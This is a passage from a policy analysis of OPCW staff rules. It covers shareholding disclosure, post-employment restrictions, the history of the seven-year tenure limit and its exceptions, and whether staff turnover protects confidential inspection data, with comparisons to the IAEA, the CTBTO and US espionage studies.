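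| Financial interest in a business | Forbidden if the official position could help the business or increase the employee's gain from it; employees must disclose an interest in any business they deal with officially | Under Rule 1.5.03, shares do not count unless they give substantial control |
| Regular outside work, paid or unpaid | Requires the Director-General's prior approval | The work must not conflict with the person's status as an international civil servant |
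| Gifts, honours, favours or pay from outside | Require prior approval, which the Director-General may grant only in exceptional cases | The Director-General may approve academic awards and commemorative tokens |

Rule 1.5.03 covers only continuous or recurring outside work, so an inspector would not need approval under it to spend a single weekend advising a chemical company. But if the company pays for the advice, Regulation 1.7, on gifts, applies.

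Because of its exemption, the rule on shares gives much weaker protection. Suppose an inspector has most of their savings, €200,000, in shares of a chemical company worth €20 billion. The inspector owns only 0.001% of the company and has no control over it, so Rule 1.5.03 does not require them to disclose the shares before inspecting one of its plants.

The inspector could also profit from what they see. If a plant's main production line has been out of action for a month and investors do not know, the inspector could sell their shares before the news becomes public. This would break the ban on using inside information for private advantage, but the OPCW would have trouble noticing the sale if it did not know the inspector owned the shares.

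The scope of the exemption is also in some doubt. It is worded to apply only to "this Rule", which deals with disclosure. The ban on financial interests is in Regulation 1.5, which the Conference adopted with no exemption for small shareholdings. The Director-General's rules must be consistent with the regulations, so an inspector with shares in a company they could favour may still be breaking the ban. Employees should not have to resolve this by legal argument.

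Some exemption is reasonable because many people own chemical shares through pension plans and investment funds, often without knowing which companies they hold, and the OPCW would gain little from long lists of tiny investments. It could exempt diversified funds but require inspectors to declare any direct holding above €10,000 in a chemical company, and not send them to inspect that company's plants. The declaration should include shares owned by a spouse, since Regulation 1.5 and Rule 1.5.03 mention only the employee's own interests.

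The same approach would help with recruits from industry. The OPCW needs people who have run chemical plants, and a new inspector may still feel loyal to a former employer or hope to return there. For the first two years, managers could avoid sending the inspector to plants run by that company or its direct competitors. This would cause little difficulty as long as other inspectors had the same expertise.

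### Jobs after leaving

The OPCW's rules on staff conduct do not impose a cooling-off period, a time after leaving during which a person may not take certain jobs. Former employees must still keep secrets, but an inspector could visit a plant in June and accept a job with its main competitor in September without breaking these rules.

American bank supervision offers a useful comparison. Since December 2005, senior examiners who leave a federal banking regulator have had to wait one year before working for a bank they recently examined or advising it for pay. The rule applies to examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for that bank for at least two months of their final year. Those who break it can be fined and banned from the banking industry for up to five years.

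This ban mainly addresses the risk that an examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may overlook its problems, so it prevents the examiner from going to that bank. An OPCW inspector could also go easy on a future employer, but the greater risk to trade secrets is that the inspector will join a competitor of the inspected plant. A copy of the American rule would not prevent that move, because it would only stop the inspector from joining the company that already owns the secrets.

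A suitable rule for the OPCW would therefore have to cover competitors. For example, an inspector who had visited a plant making a pesticide in the past two years could not take a job developing or producing that pesticide elsewhere for a year after leaving. The inspector could still work for the same company on paint or medicines. The OPCW would have to decide which products were close enough to count. The inspector's next employer would have to know about the restriction without learning which plants the inspector had visited.

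Restrictions on later jobs can put off good applicants. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao examined US federal payroll records and found that salaries clustered just below the level at which tighter restrictions on later employment begin. Some officials apparently accepted lower pay to avoid the tighter restrictions. The finding suggests that such restrictions deter some applicants, but it does not show how many people would refuse an inspection job because of a one-year ban.

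The ban would probably be a greater burden at the OPCW than at a bank regulator, because most of the OPCW's professional staff must leave within seven years and many will need another job. The OPCW could make the ban fairer by paying people who turned down work because of it. If three inspectors a year were affected and each received €90,000, the payments would total €270,000 a year, which is small compared with what one stolen production process might be worth. Without such payments, the ban would fall hardest on inspectors whose skills are useful in only one part of the industry, and they might be the specialists the OPCW most needs to recruit.

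## Why must most OPCW staff leave after seven years, and how has the rule been loosened?

Many OPCW inspectors have to find another job in mid-career because Staff Regulation 4.4 limits their total service to seven years. The member states that adopted the limit in 1999 gave reasons other than security, although it does stop most staff from collecting secrets for decades. In 2003 they began making exceptions.

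### Who must leave and who may stay

OPCW Regulation 4.4 defines the organisation as "non-career", which means nobody gets a permanent contract. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years. The OPCW may extend it if it still needs the person's particular skills, but extensions should become harder to get over time. Nobody has a right to stay for the full seven years.

New professional staff start on two-year contracts, according to the OPCW's recruitment terms. An inspector who joins in January 2027 will need extensions totalling five years to stay until the end of 2033. The most senior managers start with three years and can get up to four one-year extensions. Staff who reach retirement age may have to leave sooner. The OPCW's *Legal Adviser (Director) (D-2) (Re-opened)*, a vacancy notice for a senior legal post, gives a retirement age of 65, so a lawyer who took the job at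 61 could serve only about four years.

The regulation lets the Director-General exempt two groups. Locally recruited General Service staff, such as clerks and secretaries, may stay longer if the organisation needs them. Linguists may also stay longer, after the Director-General has consulted member states about language services. The Conference can authorise longer service for other staff in exceptional cases. The Director-General, whose term limit comes from the treaty, can serve a year longer than most of the staff.

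Member states probably did not adopt the limit mainly to stop staff from accumulating secrets, because they exempted jobs that can involve secret material. A translator may work on inspection reports and a clerk may handle confidential files, yet both can stay until they retire.

### The reasons for the limit

Most international organisations give some of their staff permanent contracts. The OPCW and the CTBTO are rare exceptions, according to Tatsuya Abe's *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題* (2007), a Japanese study of tenure limits and job security that traces how both adopted their rules.

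Negotiators began drafting the OPCW's staff regulations in late 1994. By January 1996 they had agreed to limit how long staff could serve and to base renewals on performance, but had not settled the number of years. A proposal in September 1996 would have given staff five years, a two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, two more years. The negotiators ran out of time, and the OPCW started work in 1997 without a limit.

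In February 1999 the diplomat leading the Council's talks proposed limiting service to seven years, with an eighth in exceptional cases. According to Abe, the proposal reflected member states' wish to stop staff abusing contract extensions, keep the Secretariat from becoming a bureaucracy and ensure that capable people were always available. The last aim is vague, but it may have meant keeping posts open for people with recent experience in industry, laboratories or the armed forces.

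The Director-General warned that a seven-year limit would make the OPCW work less well, cause many people to leave at the same time, and raise recruitment and training costs. The Director-General instead proposed up to three contracts of three years each, with further extensions where unavoidable. Member states did not accept the proposal, and the Conference adopted the seven-year limit on 2 July 1999. The limit applied to about 350 professional staff.

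The limit also helps give more nationalities a turn on the staff, although Abe's account does not mention this. In a staff of 350, about 50 posts fall vacant every year if each person stays for seven years, but only 14 would if each stayed for 25. A country with no citizens on the staff therefore has many more chances to place one, which helps explain why some governments later resisted exceptions.

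None of the reasons Abe reports for the limit concerns secrecy. Regulation 4.4 and nine later decisions on tenure and rehiring, dated between 2003 and 2025, do not mention it either. Some delegates may still have thought that shorter service would mean fewer leaks. States adopted the limit to prevent bureaucracy, and any protection it gives to secrets seems to be a by-product.

### When did the seven years begin?

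The Conference adopted the seven-year limit without deciding when to start counting. Some members wanted to count from the OPCW's creation in 1997. The Director-General objected because a large part of the staff would then have to leave at the same time. The Council failed to settle the question in September 1999, had still not settled it by May 2000, and then dropped it for about two and a half years.

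Abe links its return in late 2002 to a change of Director-General. The new one told the Council that, until it chose a date, seven years would be the norm but some people would get longer contracts. By March 2003 the Council was considering three dates, which would have had very different effects on an inspector who had joined in June 1997:

| Start of the seven years | Latest departure | Total service |
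|---|---|---|
| 1997 | June 2004 | 7 years |
| 2 July 1999, when the Conference adopted the limit | July 2006 | About 9 years |
| March 2003, when the Council was to decide | March 2010 | Almost 13 years |

In *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the US ambassador, Javits (2003), argued that counting the seven-year limit from 1997 would disrupt the Secretariat, sharply raise members' contributions and bring many staff complaints to the ILO tribunal. He said that counting from March 2003 would only postpone the problem. The United States supported counting from 2 July 1999, on the principle that a regulation normally takes effect when the legislators adopt it. On 28 March 2003, the Council chose the 1999 date.

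Everyone on the staff in July 1999 was still due to leave in July 2006, until a Conference decision published by the OPCW (2003) spread out the departures. Starting in 2003, an average of one-seventh of the staff covered by the limit, or about 50 people out of 350, had to leave each year. The Director-General could keep some staff beyond seven years, but this power would end on 1 January 2009. By then, the staff kept on could number no more than 10% of those employed in July 1999, and everyone who had served more than seven years had to leave by the end of 2009.

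Since the seven years were counted from 1999, nobody could have reached the limit by 2003. If too few people resigned, the Director-General could meet the target only by ending the employment of people who still had time left. The decision confirmed that the Director-General could do this when their contracts expired. According to Abe, 40 to 50 people a year left under the policy, and the personnel office's workload doubled from 2002 to 2003.

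### Challenges before the ILO tribunal

Six OPCW employees, five of whom had joined as inspectors, took their cases to the ILO tribunal after the OPCW told them in May and June 2003 that it would not extend their contracts. Most of the contracts ended that June. All six employees had started in 1997 or 1998, so none had served seven years.

They argued that the turnover target was a new condition of employment, introduced about two months before their contracts ended. The tribunal dismissed their claims in February 2005 (Judgment 2407), ruling that they had no right to another contract. It also considered the target a logical consequence of the seven-year limit, so the OPCW did not have to give any further reason for not renewing their contracts.

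Abe objects that this reasoning gives the Director-General almost unlimited discretion. Someone could lose their job for the sake of turnover without anyone considering how well they had worked. This is especially worrying in an inspectorate, because a Director-General under pressure from a government could use turnover as an excuse to remove an inspector who had written an unwelcome report. The OPCW could reduce this risk by publishing an order of departure in advance. The Council had asked the Director-General for criteria, including the principle that the first to arrive should be the first to leave.

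A CTBTO employee had more success a year earlier, in Judgment 2315. The tribunal accepted that the CTBTO could limit service to seven years and count years worked before it introduced the limit. But it ruled for the employee because their contract did not mention the limit, and it left the CTBTO's head to decide how long an extension to give. An organisation that wants to enforce a tenure limit therefore needs to refer to it in each contract, or at least in the staff regulations on which the contract is based.

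The tribunal later rejected another challenge to the OPCW's tenure policy in Judgment 2660, according to the *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* by FICSA, a federation of international staff associations. FICSA's *ILOAT 104th Session Semi Annual Review* lists the dismissal of a similar case against the IAEA, Judgment 2702. These rulings suggest that a clear limit is fairly safe from legal challenge. Most of the pressure to loosen the OPCW's limit has come from its need for experienced staff.

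### Two one-time extensions

Under the 2003 decision, the Director-General's power to keep staff beyond seven years was due to end in January 2009. In December 2006, the Conference extended it to 29 April 2012 in *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (OPCW, 2006), calling the change "a one-time measure" that set no precedent.

The decision gives no reason for the new date, but 29 April 2012 was also the final deadline for destroying declared chemical weapons. Inspectors who knew how to monitor destruction plants could therefore stay until that work was due to end. Hiring and training replacements for the last year or two would have made little sense.

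Destruction took longer than planned. In November 2011 the Conference extended the power again, to 29 April 2016, and repeated that this was a one-time measure without precedent. The decision (OPCW, 2011) was narrower than the earlier ones. It covered only the staff needed to verify destruction, and nobody who got an extension could serve more than ten years in total. The Director-General also had to report each year which posts had received extensions.

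Even the 2016 date was too early, because the last declared stockpile was not destroyed until July 2023. By then, the OPCW had another way to use experienced inspectors.

### Inspectors who come back

In December 2014 the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors for up to three years. Under the terms in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), a former inspector could return only if no other qualified candidate had relevant experience, and only after a full year away. Rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20% of the inspectorate. The Conference added that the measure set no precedent for other kinds of staff.

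It also asked the Director-General to train possible applicants from countries with little or no chemical industry. Without such training, the condition about other qualified candidates could keep favouring the same countries, because their citizens would have the experience.

The Conference renewed the scheme in 2017 and again in 2019. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) required a break of no fixed length instead of the original year away, so an inspector could leave in June and return in the autumn. It also barred a second return and required the Director-General to consider promoting serving inspectors before rehiring former ones.

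The next review was due in 2021, but the Conference did not renew the scheme until November 2022. By then, the COVID-19 pandemic had limited inspections for three years, so newer inspectors had not gained enough experience for promotion. Twenty-one team leaders were due to reach their tenure limit in 2023, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), and the Secretariat expected a shortage of experienced inspectors that year and the next.

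In July 2023, the OPCW Secretariat advertised for team leaders in a vacancy notice open only to former inspectors. Applicants needed at least six years of earlier service as inspectors and had to be able to work for another three before reaching retirement age. The jobs would start in September or October, so an inspector who had left that summer could have applied and returned as a team leader after a few weeks away. This kept useful experience in the organisation, but the break did little except preserve the idea that the OPCW does not offer careers.

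In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular service, including the 21 team leaders. The Conference renewed the scheme again in November 2024, in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The decision kept the 20% cap on rehired inspectors but applied it to authorised inspector posts instead of serving inspectors, so vacant posts no longer lower the limit. With 100 posts and 80 serving inspectors, for example, the limit is now 20 rehired inspectors instead of 16.

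By 2024 the Conference had approved this "exceptional and interim measure" five times in ten years, which suggests that the seven-year limit causes a lasting shortage of experienced inspectors. The pandemic made the shortage worse, but the scheme had begun more than five years earlier.

### Why general rehiring failed in 2023

Former inspectors could return, but former analysts, lawyers and computer specialists could not. In 2023 the Council asked two ambassadors, Susannah Gordon of New Zealand and Elizabeth Ward Neiman of Panama, to seek agreement on changes for the whole professional staff. Talks from 2020 to 2022 had covered much the same ideas.

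*Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes five meetings between September and November. The great majority of delegations supported modest changes, and agreement was emerging that the Director-General should be able to keep a few staff for up to three more years. The delegations could not agree on rehiring former staff after a long break.

Opponents feared that rehiring would further disadvantage under-represented regions. They also pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors. The two ambassadors left general rehiring out of their proposal so that the rest could pass.

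The reasoning behind the objection is that a region with few people on the staff in the past has few former employees who could return. Suppose a region supplied 10% of former staff but now supplies 20% of the good applicants. If the OPCW had 20 posts to fill, the region might get four of them through open recruitment but only two if the posts went to former staff.

The Conference adopted the rest of the proposal on 30 November 2023. Under the decision (OPCW, 2023), the Director-General may extend an employee's service one year at a time, for up to three years beyond the normal seven. Extensions may cover no more than ten posts at any time. For each extension, the organisation must need continuity in a specific function or project, and the employee must have an outstanding record, including in passing on knowledge to colleagues.

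The last condition is sensible because an employee who is hard to replace has a good chance of an extension, so without the condition the OPCW would be rewarding people for keeping their expertise to themselves.

### Why it passed in 2025

New Zealand tried again in November 2024, this time with Mexico. The Conference left the matter to the Executive Council, which approved general rehiring on 6 March 2025. The decision (OPCW, 2025) lets the Director-General open selected posts to former staff, who compete with other candidates. Anyone rehired can serve another seven years.

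The decision does not record why opponents changed their minds. The Action Plan on Geographical Representation, which the Conference adopted on the same day as the 2023 extensions, probably helped reassure worried governments.

The new scheme also protected newcomers directly by allowing at most 20 rehired staff at a time and letting each person return only once. The Director-General had to report every year on how the changes to tenure were affecting geographical representation and gender balance, and the Council would evaluate the scheme in 2027. The scheme was easier to accept as an experiment than as a permanent change. Supporters could also point to the departure of 35 inspectors in 2023 as a recent example of the limit's effect.

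The Director-General now has three ways to keep or recover experienced people:

| | Extensions for current staff | Rehired inspectors | General rehiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest decision | November 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| Extra service | Up to three years, one at a time | Up to three years | Seven years |
| Break | None | Required, with no minimum length | Normally three years |
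| Main condition | Need for continuity and an excellent record | No other qualified candidate with relevant experience | Success in competition with other candidates |
| Most people at once | 10 | 20% of authorised inspector posts | 20 |
| Review | After three years | 2026 | 2027 |

General rehiring should take few jobs from newcomers overall. If 20 people return and each stays for seven years, they will fill about three vacancies a year, a small share of the 46 that the OPCW filled in 2024. The effect could be much greater in a small specialist unit, where one returning expert might fill the only vacancy for seven years.

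Some of the protections also have gaps. The Director-General may waive the three-year break when the OPCW urgently needs a larger field of candidates, so someone could return soon after leaving. Rehired staff cannot get extensions during their second term, but the decision does not bar the OPCW from rehiring people who had extensions in their first. Someone could apparently serve seven years, receive three one-year extensions and later return for another seven, for a total of 17 years. The Council could prevent this in 2027 by capping total service.

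The Council's authority to adopt general rehiring is also open to slight doubt, because Regulation 4.4 gives the Conference the power to make exceptions for further categories of staff. The Conference had agreed beforehand to let the Council decide, which probably answers the objection, but a disappointed applicant would have found a decision by the Conference itself harder to challenge.

### Reports and reviews

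The Director-General reports every year on tenure. The OPCW's Executive Council considered the report for 2024 in July 2025, and the Conference noted it that November, according to the *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The Conference's record lists no statements about tenure, although it lists statements by Bangladesh and India on the next item, geographical representation. Neither body's record gives how many people had received extensions or returned.

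The 2024 report covered the first full year of the ten-post extensions but not general rehiring, which began later. The report on 2025 is the first that could show whether the Director-General had used the new power. It would still contain little about people on seven-year terms, who could have served at most ten months by then.

The three powers come up for review close together. The Conference was due to examine inspector rehiring at its 2026 session, and the three-year trial of extensions ended in November 2026. The Council will evaluate general rehiring at its 116th session, which should fall in October 2027 if it keeps to its usual three sessions a year. Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland, whom the Conference appointed as Director-General from July 2026, will have to justify all three powers early in her four-year term.

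It would make sense for members to consider the three schemes together. A team leader who reaches the limit might qualify for an extension now, a three-year return as an inspector, or a seven-year return through open competition. If members tightened the rules of only one scheme, the Secretariat could use another.

### Limits at the IAEA and the CTBTO

The IAEA also normally limits professional staff to seven years, but it can give some people long-term contracts. In 2025 it expected 360 staff to leave over the following seven years, 277 through retirement and 83 because they would reach the end of a final contract.

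Retirements therefore make up about 77% of the expected departures. Some of the retirees will have joined late in their careers, so the figure does not show how many spent decades at the agency. But it suggests that the seven-year limit has much less effect there than at the OPCW, where an inspector who joins at 40 would normally have to leave at 47.

The IAEA can keep someone with a rare skill without first asking member states to create an exception. But this also lets managers offer long-term contracts as a reward, and an inspector who hopes for one may hesitate to contradict a manager or annoy a powerful government. The OPCW's original limit reduced this pressure, at least for people near the end of their seven years, because they had no further contract to hope for. The newer exceptions bring some of it back, since a departing inspector may now hope for an extension or a second term.

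The CTBTO's rule is closer to the OPCW's. Under a directive issued in July 1999, professional and internationally recruited staff normally get a three-year contract, followed by up to two more of two years each. The need for turnover is an important factor in each renewal. According to Abe, the rule covers about 190 people.

The CTBTO counted the seven years from its own creation in November 1996, although its head did not issue the directive until 1999. Its earliest employees so started reaching the limit in late 2003, while the OPCW's earliest employees had until July 2006. The OPCW also put its limit in staff regulations approved by the Conference, whereas the CTBTO relied on a directive from its head, which left more room for dispute about whether the limit was part of an employee's contract.

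The CTBTO treated seven years as a general principle, which left some room for exceptions. Gordon and Ward Neiman report that several delegations and the OPCW's Secretariat cited the CTBTO and the IAEA as examples during the 2023 talks in The Hague. According to the decision that followed, comparable organisations applied their limits more flexibly and still did not offer careers.

In 2007, Abe suggested the simpler approach of setting different limits for different jobs. An accountant can learn most of the necessary skills at another international organisation, so a seven-year limit does little harm in the finance office. Inspection and verification are much more specialised. The OPCW has moved in this direction by letting inspectors return, but only under temporary powers that the Conference has to renew every two or three years.

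A permanent ten-year limit for inspectors, for example, would give them about as much time as seven years and a three-year return do now, without the pointless break. An engineer considering leaving a chemical company would also know from the start how long the new job could last. But governments from under-represented regions would lose a regular opportunity to object, and there would be fewer vacancies, since a group of 100 inspectors would need about ten recruits a year instead of 14. The OPCW could offset part of that loss by training more candidates from those regions, as the Conference has asked it to do since 2014.

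## Does a limit on service protect secrets, and what expertise does it cost?

The seven-year limit could help protect secrets, although OPCW members did not adopt it for that purpose. An inspector who leaves after seven years knows about fewer plants than one who stays for twenty. But the OPCW must then hire a replacement, so more people learn its secrets and more of them go on to work elsewhere. There is too little evidence to measure either effect well, but it suggests that the limit gives some protection against spying by governments and little against leaks to industry. The loss of expertise is clearer, at least among inspectors.

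### How a limit could protect secrets

An inspector who visits eight plants a year has seen 56 after seven years and 160 after twenty. A government or company that recruits the inspector after twenty years gets secrets from nearly three times as many plants, and can also ask how their processes compare.

Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, did damage of this kind. He joined the agency in the 1980s, later trained new officers, and began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He gave the Russians the name and assignment of every trainee he had worked with, and each extra year of teaching had made that list longer. Katherine Herbig describes the case in a 2017 study for PERSEREC, the US defence department's research centre on personnel security.

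The argument for limiting service is weaker for people who can copy files. A system administrator might be able to copy most of a database in the first month, so it matters much less whether that person stays for seven years or twenty.

A limit also gives foreign intelligence services less time to recruit someone, and it cuts short any undetected spying. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst, reported to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest in 2001. A seven-year limit would have ended her access about ten years sooner.

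An inspector who returns to the same plant year after year may grow friendly with its managers, and then accept their explanations too easily or mention how a competitor solved a problem. This is a minor danger at the OPCW because its inspectors rarely return to most plants. The largest category is plants that make chemicals outside the treaty's three lists. In 2013 the researcher Alexander Kelle calculated that the OPCW, at its planned rate of 157 inspections a year, would need at least another 20 years to visit each remaining plant in this category once. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), a report by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, quotes his estimate.

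### How a limit could put secrets at risk

An employee who leaves the OPCW still remembers secrets, and the replacement has to learn them. The OPCW can no longer dismiss the person who left, and the secrecy agreement expires after five years.

Staff who must leave also have to look for work while they still have access to secrets. An inspector in their sixth year may apply to a chemical company whose competitors they have inspected. The company could learn a secret just by asking which production methods work best, because the candidate has a strong reason to give an impressive answer.

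People may also feel less loyal to an employer that is bound to let them go. Zhang and Inomata (2012) list lower loyalty among the drawbacks of forced departure in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN bodies run themselves. One benefit they list is that former staff can take what they learned at the agency back to institutions in their own countries. Neither list mentions confidentiality, although this benefit becomes a problem when the knowledge concerns another country's enrichment plant rather than radiation safety.

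### A worked example

Suppose an inspectorate has 280 staff who all serve the longest term the rules allow, and their departures are spread evenly across the years. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe the OPCW.

| | Seven-year limit | Twenty-year career |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving each year | 40 | 14 |
| Former staff still within a five-year secrecy agreement | 200 | 70 |
| Average service of current staff | 3.5 years | 10 years |
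| People with access to secrets over 20 years | 1,080 | 560 |

With a seven-year limit, one-seventh of the staff, or 40 people, leave each year. After five years, 200 former employees are still bound by their secrecy agreements. The last row adds 20 years of recruits to the original staff: 280 + (20 × 40) = 1,080.

The limit reduces average experience by about two-thirds, nearly doubles the number of people who learn secrets, and nearly triples the number who have recently left. The real differences would be smaller, because many people allowed to stay for twenty years would leave sooner.

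Whether the limit reduces leaks depends on when people are most likely to leak. Over 20 years, the 280 staff work a total of 5,600 person-years under either rule. If one employee in a thousand leaks something each year, the inspectorate can expect 5.6 leaks in both cases. Other assumptions give different results:

| Yearly risk that an employee leaks | Expected leaks in 20 years, seven-year limit | Expected leaks in 20 years, twenty-year career |
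|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% in the first year, rising by 0.01 percentage points each year | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.5% in the first year, 0.1% in every other year | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.5% in the last year, 0.1% in every other year | 8.8 | 6.7 |

If an inspector's risk of leaking rises steadily with service, the limit prevents about a third of the leaks. If the risk is highest among new recruits, the limit leads to more leaks, because 800 people serve a first year over 20 years instead of 280. It also leads to more leaks if the risk is highest just before inspectors leave, since more people serve a last year too.

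The table counts all leaks equally and leaves out former staff. We can correct for both by counting what one person learns in a year as one unit of secrets and assuming that each unit becomes worthless after five years. The staff learn 280 units a year, so at any time current and former staff together remember 1,400 units that still have value.

The tenure rule does not change that total, but it changes who holds the secrets. The number of valuable units a person remembers falls from five on leaving to none five years later, so recent leavers average 2.5 each. Under the seven-year limit, the 200 recent leavers hold 500 units, compared with 175 for the 70 recent leavers under twenty-year careers.

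If people are as likely to leak after leaving as before, the inspectorate can expect to lose the same amount of secret information with or without a limit on service. The limit replaces a few large leaks with more small ones. It reduces the total loss only if people become less likely to leak once they have left.

Employees probably pose less risk of spying for a foreign government after they leave. A serving employee can look up whatever a foreign intelligence service asks for, while a former one can offer only memories and any papers they kept. Leaving probably does not reduce the risk to trade secrets, because the easiest way to pass on a production method is to take a job with a competitor.

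### When do insiders offend?

The best available evidence on when people start spying comes from American cases. PERSEREC examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 51% were at least 40 when they started, compared with 24% of those who began in the 1980s, when many offenders were young soldiers and sailors.

This figure does not show that long-serving employees are the greater risk. A 45-year-old may have joined the month before, and inspectorates mostly recruit people who already have years of experience. The figure also needs a comparison with people who did not spy. If 60% of all employees with similar access were over 40, for example, a 51% share of the spies would mean that older employees were less likely to spy than younger ones. The 67 also included people who were not insiders in the usual sense,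 such as a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk.

The study gives only limited support to the argument that foreign services need time to win people over. Most of those who began spying after 1990 volunteered. Of the 66 people whose route into espionage is known, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, about a quarter, and friends and relatives recruited another 11. Volunteers may also take years to decide to spy, but a foreign service does not need that time to persuade them.

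Long spying careers have become less common. Among spies who began before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. A seven-year limit on employment would therefore have cut short only a minority of the recent cases, although a spy like Montes can do more harm than many amateurs. A limit is also not enough by itself. It would not have kept Montes out, because a friend had recruited her for Cuba before she began her intelligence career.

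*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined a narrower group of 83 people convicted of taking information or other property from the US defence department. Only nine appeared to have chosen their jobs to steal. The other 74 seem to have turned against their employer after joining, which counts against the idea that new recruits are the main danger. The finding does not show how long they had served before they turned.

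Events at work seem to matter. In 20 of the 83 cases, a setback such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance contributed to the decision. Thirteen people hoped to improve their career prospects. These findings raise a concern about a tenure limit, which makes everyone lose their job and look for another. Inspectors who have known their leaving date for seven years may accept it calmly, but those who are refused an extension they hoped for have more reason to feel wronged.

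The IAEA's system can produce this kind of grievance. Zhang and Inomata heard of two equally competent employees whom managers had recommended for long-term contracts. The agency needed both but limited the share of staff on such contracts, so one stayed and the other had to leave. Nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice.

### Leaks after leaving

Some people start offending only after their access ends. PERSEREC counted ten who relied on memory and two who had kept documents to sell. Robert Hoffman left the US Navy in 2011 after 20 years, many of them working with submarine sensors. The FBI wrote to him posing as a Russian contact, and within hours he agreed to help. He wrote down secrets from memory, including information that could have helped Russia track American submarines.

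Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, was unhappy with the terms of his retirement in 1989. He took home classified papers on stealth and anti-submarine programmes and later offered them to undercover agents for $100,000. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by checking for unusual copying in an employee's last months, but checking 40 leavers a year takes much more work than checking 14.

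These twelve people account for only about 6% of the 209 cases. This supports the view that serving employees pose the main risk of spying for governments, although someone who relies on memory may be harder to catch.

What a person remembers can still be worth money years later. Nicholson went to prison in 1997, but from 2006 he used his son to pass more information to the Russians, who paid $47,000. They wanted to know how the Americans had caught him about ten years earlier. The OPCW's secrecy agreement would have expired long before 2006.

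Both studies rely on public information about people who were caught. They come from the same research centre and share many cases, so they do not independently confirm each other. Jaros and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the defence department.

The results are even less certain to apply to international inspectors. Most of the Americans betrayed their own government, whereas an inspector who describes a foreign plant to officials at home may feel patriotic. The studies also mainly cover government secrets, so they give little idea of how often inspectors would take a manufacturer's methods to a competitor.

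The case for the limit as a security measure is therefore weak. The limit probably reduces the damage a long-serving spy can do, but these studies don't show that risk rises with years of service. An organisation worried mainly about trade secrets would do better to control which jobs people take after leaving than to make more people leave.

### What the OPCW loses when people leave

In the worked example, 40 of the 280 staff are in their first year under the seven-year limit, compared with 14 under twenty-year careers. If newcomers need a year to become fully useful, the limit keeps about 14% of the workforce in training instead of 5%. Under twenty-year careers, 65% of the staff have more than seven years' experience, which nobody has under the limit.

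The OPCW does not publish enough figures for a similar calculation about its staff. The Secretariat briefed member states on turnover in September 2023, but Gordon and Ward Neiman's report on those talks omits the numbers. According to the OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025), the organisation completed 59 recruitments in 2023, when 35 inspectors reached their limit. If it replaced all 35 that year, their replacements made up more than half of its recruitment.

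Member states have acknowledged the problem in their decisions. When they renewed the inspector rehiring scheme in 2019, they called it "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate, according to the OPCW. They also asked that rehired inspectors train colleagues, add to technical databases and act as mentors. These governments had wanted to prevent a permanent bureaucracy, so they probably would not have kept making exceptions if newcomers could easily replace the people who left.

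The limit has also affected work outside the inspectorate. In 2024 the internal oversight office could not carry out two information technology audits, partly because its auditor had reached the end of their tenure and partly because the office was reorganising. The office has only five professional posts, so losing one specialist can stop a whole line of work. These audits also matter for confidentiality because they can reveal weaknesses in the systems that hold secret files.

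Staff shortages delayed two other projects that year. The OPCW paused an upgrade to its system for analysing verification data when the work was 60% complete, against a target of 90%. An upgrade to the database of industry declarations reached 40%, against a target of 60%. In its report, the OPCW does not attribute these shortages to the tenure limit, so the delays are weaker evidence than the missed audits.

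Other results suggest that the inspectorate coped well. In 2024 it completed all its industry inspections within the required ten days, up from 85% in 2022, even though many experienced inspectors had left in between. But an inspector can finish a report on time and still miss a sign of weapons production. The Secretariat also rated all the verification staff assigned to unusual missions, such as investigations of alleged attacks, as fully prepared, though it was judging its own staff.

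In 2013, Ralf Trapp, a chemical weapons expert, doubted that future inspectors would recognise a plant secretly involved in weapons work. The Clingendael institute, which quotes him, links this doubt to the seven-year limit on service and to the shrinking amount of weapons work from which inspectors can learn.

That work has since shrunk further. The OPCW completed 52 inspections connected with chemical weapons and their former production sites in 2023, and 29 in 2024. An inspector who joined in July 2023, when the destruction of declared stockpiles ended, will normally have to leave by July 2030. After that, the only inspectors who have seen any of that destruction will be those serving under an exception. Exercises can teach some of the same skills but can't fully replace that experience.

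From 2022 to 2024, the OPCW formally interviewed every departing employee who had core knowledge, to try to keep that knowledge in the organisation. An interview can record where a file is or why a team changed its sampling method. It is less useful for teaching a newcomer to notice that a pipe or a ventilation system looks wrong for the declared product. Newcomers learn this better by visiting plants with an experienced colleague.

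### The IAEA's mixed system

The IAEA keeps some staff and makes others leave, and its choices give a rough idea of which jobs its managers think need long experience. In November 2011, 54% of the 419 professionals in its safeguards department, which carries out inspections, had long-term contracts. Zhang and Inomata put the share at 29% for management and the offices reporting directly to the Director General. It was 18% in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation.

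The department that handles much of the agency's most sensitive information about states therefore kept the largest share of its staff. The IAEA may have accepted more insider risk to retain skill, or its managers may have trusted long-serving inspectors more than a constant flow of new ones. Either way, the figures suggest that it did not consider regular turnover essential to protecting secrets.

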